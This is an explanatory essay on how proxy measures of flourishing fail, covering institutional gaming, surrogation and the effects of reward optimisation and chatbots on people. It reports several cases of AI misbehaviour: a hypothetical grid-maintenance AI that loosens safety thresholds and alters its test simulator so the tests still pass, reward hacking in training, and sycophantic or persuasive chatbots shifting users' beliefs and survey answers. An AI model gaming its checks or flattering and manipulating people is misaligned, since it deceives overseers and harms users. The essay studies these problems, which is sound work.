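Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective would have to contain. The objective they study scores only outcomes, not how the system reaches them. The designer fixes it before the system learns how the world works, and the system then chooses the policy that maximises it. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes are attainable.

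Under these assumptions, the information a safe objective needs is at least roughly

bits needed to pick out one good outcome / chance that a given outcome is attainable

The division is there because a single good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply a second, a third and so on. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to list millions or billions of them.

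The conclusion depends heavily on such figures. Suppose that optimising an arbitrary objective scores 0.001, that the threshold for safety is 0.5, and that a capable system could bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The exact formula then gives a minimum of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. This is only a minimum, so a novel's worth of instructions might not be enough. But the theorem alone does not establish that a safe objective is unattainable.

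The assumption that outcomes reveal nothing about each other is also unrealistic. If residents do well with a clinic at one end of a street, they would very probably do well with it at the other end. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be huge. Their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, so a designer gains little from having many versions of the same good result.

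Their account of where the danger comes from is more persuasive. They imagine an AI system that maintains the software of a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds, and then it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A system that acted at random would be useless, but it would be unlikely to manage either step, so the grid would keep running.

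The same reasoning leads to a hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised at some strength, will improve on the starting point. The proof requires only that some of the policies that look equally good at the outset may really be better than others. An imperfect objective can therefore be useful to a system with limited power. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and strength exist, so the officials can't infer from it that their own flourishing score is such a proxy, or how strongly to optimise it.

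### Everything on the list, at the wrong rates

Adding the missing attributes may not solve the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a system whose objective includes everything people care about can still do badly. They call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it reduces true value to the lowest possible level, and they look for catastrophic proxies that would pass a test of agreement with human values.

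The simplest model has two trains, two switches and four possible outcomes. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A proxy that matches these values except for putting the crash at 1.0 is right for three of the four outcomes, but an optimiser that follows it will crash the trains. In a model with a continuous range of outcomes, a proxy can lead to the worst outcome however strict the test of its agreement with human values is, because it can match those values almost everywhere and have one very narrow spike at the worst point.

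In their third model, the proxy includes every attribute but trades them off at different rates from the true goal. Suppose the region can reach any combination of health and friendship scores whose squares add up to 100 or less, and residents value a point of health twice as much as a point of friendship. The best combination is worth 22.4 to them. A system with the two weights reversed would choose one worth 17.9, a fifth less. A system that put almost all the weight on friendship would choose one worth about 10.

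Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist and do not address how likely training is to produce one. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. The health example, in which moderately wrong weights do moderate damage, seems a better guide than the spike to an index like Ruan and colleagues' *F*. If so, including all the important dimensions is worth the effort, though errors in the weights would still do harm.

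### What researchers have measured

Gao and his co-authors ran the classic experiment in 2022. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. The team used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges so that they could measure the true score as well as the proxy score. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised chatbots against those proxies. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance between the new chatbot and the original, then fell as optimisation continued.

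Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much it would help to add judging data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 128 test questions, they generated 8,192 answers and used the proxy to select the best from samples of different sizes. They repeated this with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

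In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted distance from the original model. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation adds no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In the simplest version of the formula, raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The measured peaks followed the curve closely, even when random noise had reversed a third of the judgements. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the flattening. The judge was also a model, and Aouad and colleagues propose testing the law on human preferences. If it holds for flourishing, the region could survey hundreds of times as many residents and still earn the right to only slightly harder optimisation.

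*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse result from training a model on legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 questions not used in training fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers looked more expert, with more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. In a separate check on 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50 percent after 15 training steps to 33 percent after 45, out of a planned 476. The recorded distance from the original model was still below 0.01, so only a very tight limit on distance could have prevented the loss.

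The effect of optimisation depends on which outputs the proxy overrates as well as on how hard the system optimises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a model small enough to calculate exactly. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then, under more pressure, lowered it to 0.40. That is above the starting point, so by the threshold in *Correlated Proxies* no hacking had occurred, although most of the gain had been lost. A restricted method that could not concentrate on the rare outputs ended at 0.60. But when the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the same restricted method ended with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

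### How far this reaches a flourishing index

The theorems about omitted attributes and catastrophic outcomes assume that a system pursues a fixed objective to the limit. An AI system that maximised Ruan and colleagues' weighted sum of profit and flourishing would come close to meeting this assumption between reviews. A council that reads and debates an annual flourishing report is much further from meeting it, because its members consider few options and know things about the region that no index contains.

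In theory, revising the index can help a great deal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can keep total value rising by repeatedly redirecting the system towards whatever currently matters most, but only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the system can also hold every attribute the index omits constant while it works, the process ends at the best possible state. The benefit seen in language models is more modest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

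The officials' main obstacle to revising the index is time. A yearly survey can show that villagers have no doctor, but if a new kind of schooling makes pupils lonely as adults, the system may have redesigned every school before anyone finds out. Revision also depends on somebody noticing what the index omits.

Using the index only for monitoring removes the reward for manipulating it, and no system pushes residents into conditions the data never covered. But some regressional failure remains once anyone acts on the figures. Suppose officials compare 40 districts, find the one with the largest rise in life satisfaction and copy its policies everywhere. If real differences and errors are equally large, about half of that district's lead was luck, so the officials would need to shrink their estimate of it even though nobody had tried to cheat.

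Pursuing the index weakly, for instance by choosing the best of five budgets instead of the best of 10,000, keeps the system away from the rarest and largest errors. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of five still delivers a real gain of about 0.08 points, compared with 0.27 from the wider search. If the errors had a heavy tail, giving up that difference would be a small sacrifice for that protection. A narrow search would protect the region much less against common errors. People tend to report higher well-being by telephone than on the web, so a plan to interview more residents by telephone would raise the score without improving anyone's life, and could easily be among the first five the system considers.

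## How institutions come to pursue the measure instead of the goal

People in an institution can replace a goal with its measure even if no AI system is optimising anything. They can do this without searching through thousands of budgets, and most can do it without cheating.

Suppose the region's council publishes a yearly relationships score for each of its 40 districts, so that residents can see how village life is holding up after the clinic closures. At first nothing depends on the score, but in the third year the council ties part of each district manager's bonus to it. The managers start to favour whatever the survey asks about, such as how many friends people saw last week, and spend less on home visits to frail residents, who seldom answer surveys. A few managers hold the survey in the week after the summer fair. The council promotes the managers with the best scores, and those managers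 train the next ones. By the twelfth year, the council's plan for stronger communities aims only to raise the score to 7.5.

Promotion can spread a trick that few people use. Suppose 100 managers do equally good work, and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Then 20 of them add 0.3 points to their scores by choosing a good week for the survey. If the council promotes the ten highest scorers, on average five or six of them will be managers who chose the week, and the council won't know that anyone did.

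The American bank Wells Fargo went through most of these steps. It wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked them by cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Managers set demanding quotas and paid staff for meeting them. Employees then opened 3.5 million accounts and credit cards without customers' consent, which damaged those relationships. In a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argue that the bank had come to treat cross-selling as its strategy, when it was only a metric for that strategy.

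### Kentucky's school tests

Wells Fargo's staff broke the law, but a measure can also lose its meaning when people do roughly what their employers ask. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, paid cash rewards to schools whose scores rose enough, and penalized schools whose scores fell. Samples of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that doesn't score individual schools. Teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for the NAEP, so it served as a hold-out measure, a measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising.

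Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two tests in a 1998 report for the research organisation RAND. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above 77 percent of the original group. Reading scores on the national test did not rise. In mathematics, from 1992 to 1996, fourth-graders gained 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on the national one, and eighth-graders gained 0.52 and 0.13.

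Some of the gap could come from differences in what the tests covered, but Kentucky had based its test partly on the national one, so broad improvements in learning should have raised both. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower their national scores every year, so it could explain the slower growth only if their effort kept falling. The mathematics results suggest that pupils did learn something, but that anyone who relied on the state test would have thought they had improved about four times as much as they had.

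### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook's case is closer to the region's, because the company introduced its measure in the name of well-being. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spent most of their time. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and said he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed, and also reports a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

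Staff created a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and arranged the feed to maximize it. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. The company then multiplied the points by a factor based on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

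Before those multipliers, a family photograph with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would earn 200 + 5 × 30 = 350 points. A post that started an argument, with 20 likes and 40 significant comments, would earn 20 + 40 × 30 = 1,220. Apart from the multiplier, the formula scored a significant comment from a happy relative the same as one from an angry stranger.

Facebook got some of what it wanted. Time on the site fell, comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

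Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's formula. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. In April 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party estimated the change to the formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks but ultimately used what worked.

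Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. The company did this for civic and health content in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to her memo, added that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI, its measure of "meaningful social interactions", to improve people's experience, but it would now reject improvements that materially lowered MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave signals such as likely resharing less weight for political content.

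The documents are good evidence that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers noticed, but weaker evidence about its effect on society. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had reason to complain, the parties estimated their own behaviour, and Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The reported findings concern the quality of posts, and none directly measures users' well-being. It is also unclear how far the company's leaders substituted the measure for the goal. Zuckerberg may have come to see MSI as well-being, or he may have protected it because it was good for business.

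### Losing sight of the goal

The Spanish parties knew that they were posting attacks for attention. People in an organisation can also start to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy, without noticing the difference. Management researchers call this surrogation. For example, a hotel manager who has to please guests may come to think that the job is to raise the guest survey score.

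Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the idea in two experiments on pay. They started from a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who found that people often replace a hard question, such as "Is the customer happy?", with an easier one, such as "Did the score go up?" Surrogation, or treating the measure as the goal, was more common among participants whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than among those whose pay depended on several measures of the same aim. Several measures that sometimes conflict may remind people that none of them is the goal.

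In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that participants who helped select the strategy surrogated less. Those who only deliberated about it showed no such improvement. A council that consults its managers about the meaning of community and then announces a score may therefore gain little from the consultation.

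Surrogation is hard to separate from ordinary self-interest in experiments like these. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine treatment plans, all within the accepted safety range, that saved money by lowering water quality. Half received a fixed sum worth $5, and the others received a fifth of the savings in an experimental currency. On the scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Akinyele describes the difference as surrogation. But participants with the bonus earned more by choosing a cheaper plan, so they could have understood that clean water was the goal and still chosen a cheaper plan for the money.

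Experiments without a bonus avoid this problem. *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure alone made managers surrogate, or treat the measure as the goal, even when their pay did not depend on it. It also found that surrogating took less mental effort than not doing so. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found consistent evidence in brain scans. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people read phrases about measures than phrases about strategy. People who responded more slowly surrogated less.

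If so, the region's council could not avoid the problem just by leaving the relationships score out of bonuses. Flourishing is a very abstract goal, and a score of 6.8 is easy to read. However, people in the experiments played a manager for only an hour and had no frail residents to visit. A real manager who sees the villages every week may find it easier to remember what the score leaves out, or may have forgotten it after ten years.

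### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen presents a related but broader idea in *Value Capture* (2024). He describes a relative's holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too little walking and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily total. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than friendship, but there was no "Artbit or Friendbit to compete" with the step count.

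Nguyen's definition of value capture has three parts. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, typically a number. That version, unaltered, then comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen does not call it value capture when someone counts steps for a few months, asks whether they feel healthier and drops the count if they don't, because that person still controls how they use the number.

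Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that, before the ranking existed, applicants had to ask themselves whether they wanted to do research, join a corporate firm or serve a poor community, because schools had different missions. Once the ranking appeared, most applicants they studied seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave the mission up. Nguyen argues that the schools may have kept their values and only responded to pressure, while the applicants took their values from the ranking.

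Governments can also come to pursue a measure instead of the goal. The team behind the UN's Human Development Index published it with a long report and a warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, although the UN attached no reward to it. This example fits the experiments in which a measure had an effect without any bonus. But governments still had something at stake, because a high rank can bring prestige and a low one can embarrass them before an election.

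Nguyen also describes a less visible form, application capture, in which people keep their original words for what they value but use the number to judge whether they have achieved it. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by its citations. The region's council could do the same with flourishing. Its members would still describe flourishing as friendship, health and meaning if asked, but they would look at the score in every budget meeting, so an audit of their stated aims would not reveal the problem.

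People often choose value capture, and it can help them, as when a step counter gets them to walk. Nguyen does not argue that it is always wrong, and he accepts that good values can come from outside, since everyone learns values from parents, teachers and friends. He objects that an institution's measures may fit a person badly. An institution needs measures that stay the same from year to year and mean the same in every office, while people find out what suits them by trying things and adjusting. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rocks, and happy once he looked for elegant routes. In the region, the retired man may not call the people in the waiting room his friends. If the survey counts only friends, a council that trusts it will not know that he has lost anything.

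Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, begins with his own career. According to 99% Invisible, he started to judge his work by the rankings of philosophy journals, although nobody told him to, and became so bored that he almost left the profession. The book asks why scores are liberating in games but deadening in institutions. Part of the answer, according to Publishers Weekly, is that a game's scoring rules give players room to be creative, while institutional scores make policies rigid. Players can also put a board game away after an evening, but residents can't opt out of the score used to set their district's budget.

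### Why the pressure doesn't always win

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, try to explain all such cases with one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator with a goal uses a proxy to reward or select agents. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting the plague paid residents for each rat tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

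John and colleagues think that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough that some actions affect the proxy and the goal differently. A district manager in the region might have three options:

- A new evening bus helps people meet and also raises the relationships score.
- Visits to frail residents help them but barely affect the score, because few of them answer the survey.
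- A survey in the week after the summer fair raises the score and helps nobody.

A bonus makes the bus and the survey date more attractive and the visits less so. The survey date also costs the least of the three, and promotion can favour it too, even if no manager is dishonest. On one account, the same process can occur without anyone intending it, as when addictive drugs act directly on the brain's signals of value.

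John and colleagues do not claim that a measure always fails. Sometimes pressure only inflates it, as when all school grades rise but may still show who did better. Sometimes people cannot raise the proxy without also achieving the goal. A regulator that faces pressure of its own, such as a company with competitors, has to correct a misleading measure or suffer for it. They expect the worst failures in institutions that face no such pressure. They also admit that nobody has rigorously tested their idea that more complex systems fail more.

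One objection in the commentaries published with the paper was that people constantly use proxies as rules of thumb, such as choosing a busy restaurant, and feedback doesn't make these rules break down. The likely reason is that the person who uses the rule and the person who benefits from it want the same thing. This narrows the theory and suggests that the council should worry most where managers and residents want different things. Another commentator pointed out that institutions often adopted metrics because personal judgement had been unfair or corrupt. Removing the relationships score would not remove bias if managers then gave grants to villages where they had friends.

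### English hospital waiting times

Targets can also work as intended. Around 2000, some patients in England waited more than a year for planned operations. Tony Blair's government set maximum waits, published hospital ratings and warned managers that they could lose their jobs if they failed. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper and colleagues, compares England with Scotland, which did not apply the same pressure. It finds that the targets shortened waits in England, with no apparent decline in other care or in patients' health when they left hospital.

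Another target required hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the cluster of patients who left emergency departments just before the limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14 percent. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, which raised costs, but the evidence suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved the lives.

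Staff gamed these targets as well. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that hospitals kept some patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. Auditors had earlier found that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered the waiting-list records of nearly 6,000 patients. The worst case was Stafford Hospital, where many patients suffered appalling neglect. A public inquiry concluded in 2013 that this was partly because its board had put waiting targets, financial balance and a more independent legal status ahead of acceptable care.

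Shorter waits prevented deaths, even though there was gaming. Results in American schools were also mixed. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that the No Child Left Behind law of 2002, which penalised schools with poor results on state tests, raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national test by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007 but did not raise fourth-grade reading scores. Defenders of metrics can fairly say that the people who set them are often at fault. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* compares criticism of metrics to blaming speedometers for drunk driving.

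A shorter wait, which the hospital targets measured, is part of what patients want and often makes treatment work better. Few measures of flourishing have this advantage. Staff could fake some waits, but treating people sooner was a reliable way to meet the target. The region could therefore reasonably reward a clinic for seeing patients within a week. Rewarding it for raising the relationships score would be riskier, because managers can easily influence survey answers but have few reliable ways to help people make friends.

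### What AI guidance could change

Kentucky's teachers saw test results once a year, while publishers on Facebook could see within hours which posts did well. Facebook's automated system decided what billions of people saw, and within about fifteen months of the announcement a party reported changing most of what it posted. This is evidence that people can adapt quickly to an algorithm's measure. An AI guidance system that recalculated district scores every week might have the same effect on managers, though nobody has shown this in a government.

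AI also makes it easier to count things. It could turn visit notes, complaints and the minutes of village meetings into figures, which might let managers weigh a measure of friendship against waiting times and costs. The evidence from Choi and colleagues suggests that managers with several measures should be less likely to mistake one of them for the goal. But if the system combines all the figures into one score and ranks budgets by it, managers again have a single measure, and they may trust it more because so much information went into it.

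AI may also weaken institutional memory, though this is conjecture. The officials who chose the relationships score would remember the argument about the waiting room, but after thirty years most of them will have retired. If AI has taken over much of the analysis, fewer junior staff will have learned from them why the council chose that score or what it leaves out. The experiments on choosing a strategy give this worry some support, because officials who only discuss and approve a system's proposals resemble the participants whose deliberation did not protect them. Yet staff forget such things without AI too, and a system that kept the council's reasons could show them to every new manager alongside the score. Busy managers might not read them, just as governments had the long report that came with the Human Development Index and mostly looked at the ranking.

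## When AI changes the people who are being measured

A manager who times the survey for the week after the summer fair raises the score without changing anybody. An AI guidance system can go further, because it may answer residents' questions, plan their children's lessons and decide which services they have. If it changes the residents themselves, their answers can improve while their lives stay the same or get worse. For the retired man who lost his waiting room, this could happen in three ways:

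- The system influences what he reports. A council chatbot talks to him about the new hospital just before the survey, and he answers 7. He is as lonely as he was last week, when he would have answered 5.
- The system changes what he wants. After years of pleasant evenings with a screen he no longer cares for company, so his 7 is sincere.
- The system removes the experience that would have shown him what he lost. He would still enjoy a morning among neighbours, but he never has one, and he has stopped thinking about it.

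If the chatbot changed only what he reports and not how he feels, asking him again a month later might expose the error. If he now wants less company, asking again won't help, because he is describing his feelings accurately. If he has only forgotten what company is like, a morning with other people could change his answer.

Adaptive preferences and rescaling can have similar effects without any AI. An AI system adds a danger because officials judge it by answers it can influence. If its training rewards higher scores, it will tend to change people in whatever way raises those scores.

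### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences should be used to judge an AI system that can change those preferences. In the usual mathematical model, a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times.

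Suppose the region can keep a weekly village market or replace it with home delivery, and residents would rate a year of each like this:

| Who is rating | Market | Home delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Residents now | 7 | 4 |
| The same residents after five years of home delivery | 5 | 8 |

If only the earlier preferences count, the market stays. But this rule can also trap people. If the officials had installed the system after the switch, it would have kept home delivery even if residents later changed their minds. The rule also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates.

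A rule that counts only later preferences favors home delivery and anything else that makes people easier to please. In another example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see only conspiracies. Bob would object beforehand, but the rule counts only his later approval. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

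Officials could instead score each year by the preferences that residents have in that year. Over ten years the market scores higher, with 70 points against 5 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 60 for home delivery. Over thirty years home delivery scores higher, with 5 × 4 + 25 × 8 = 220 against 210. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change. If the changed person's average score is higher than any achievable without the change, influencing the person becomes the best policy once the period is long enough. A test of long-run flourishing lengthens the period on purpose, so it can make such influence the best policy. Short periods cause a different problem. Clickbait pleases people today but reduces their trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it.

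Considered preferences, meaning what residents would want if they were well informed and had thought it over, seem the most attractive standard. But somebody has to decide what counts as well considered, so the officials again face the dispute over what a good life includes. Derek's case can also recur, because satisfying the preferences the officials chose may change residents so that they no longer have those preferences.

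Carroll and colleagues also consider rules that compare outcomes with a world without the system. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. It blocks home delivery, because today's residents prefer the market. It would also block lessons that teach a child to love reading, if the child would rather not start. In several of the examples, inaction is the only option it allows.

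They compare eight rules and find that each either invites undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and assume that the designer already knows everyone's preferences and how these will change, so real cases would be harder. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory. They point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation. The table above, for example, would fit the reluctant reader as well as the market. Officials therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation by looking only at ratings, and need to know how the change came about.

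### When approval becomes the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.

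The ratings were probably only one of several causes. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The lesson is clearer in the decision to launch, where OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret being flattered, but not if they have grown to need flattery.

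Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar effects in ordinary use of the company's chatbot, Claude. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations by whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships or how to live.

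In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have happened. Users who had sent messages written by the chatbot and then regretted it ("it wasn't me") gave low ratings. But conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got above-average ratings, and most of those users expressed no regret. Approval fell when people noticed the harm, so the ratings were least reliable when people didn't notice it and most needed protection.

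These data are limited because few users rate anything, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to provoke harmful deference. Selecting the answers it scored highest left such deference about as common as before. Training on people's preferences therefore doesn't have to make the problem worse, but it didn't solve it in this test.

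### Eight weeks of hints or one conversation

How easily an AI system could change survey answers depends on how it tries to change them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 Americans spend four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

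Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on the full three-question scale, which was barely significant, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert version rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject. Its passing mentions were also weak arguments. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

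For the region, this is reassuring about a chatbot that drops hints while helping someone plan a holiday. It is much less reassuring about the survey, because a survey raises the subject directly, and the covert chatbot had no natural way to do so. If the AI system conducted the interviews, or talked residents through the council's achievements just before they answered, the situation would be closer to the open conversation. If life satisfaction answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and move as easily as opinions on basic income, one such conversation would add 0.72 points, almost as much as people in the German panel lost by becoming unemployed.

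Even the covert effect would matter by the standards of public policy. It would add about 0.07 points, more than twenty-five times the average gain of 0.0025 points from the better schools and closed clinics, but the comparison with 40 districts could not reliably detect it.

Residents probably have firmer views of their own lives than of basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because few Americans have settled opinions on it. They also measured the larger effect immediately after the conversation, and some of it may fade. In a side experiment, people who had been asked to discuss social media talked with a chatbot that praised it. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But even a temporary effect is enough to skew a survey taken on the same day as the conversation.

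### Higher expectations of other people

A chatbot can also change the standard by which people judge their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-week experiment that Ruan and colleagues cite. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

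By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic one. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

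The effect was small, the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, and three weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The result still matters for measurement because the relationships score fell even though people saw their friends as much as before. A change in people's standards can therefore make an institution look worse as well as better.

Giving people a choice did not protect them. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

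What people want can also diverge from what they enjoy. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a system judged by demand would have seemed to keep improving while its users enjoyed it less. People at first found the warmer versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations also increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warmer versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

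### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, could combine all these effects. VanderWeele and Teubner warn that they may ease loneliness while reducing the time users spend with other people. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele also argues that an endlessly agreeable companion creates expectations that no real friend can meet. People then get less practice at friendship and become worse at it. Ruan and colleagues add that a question about loneliness does not capture this loss of social skill.

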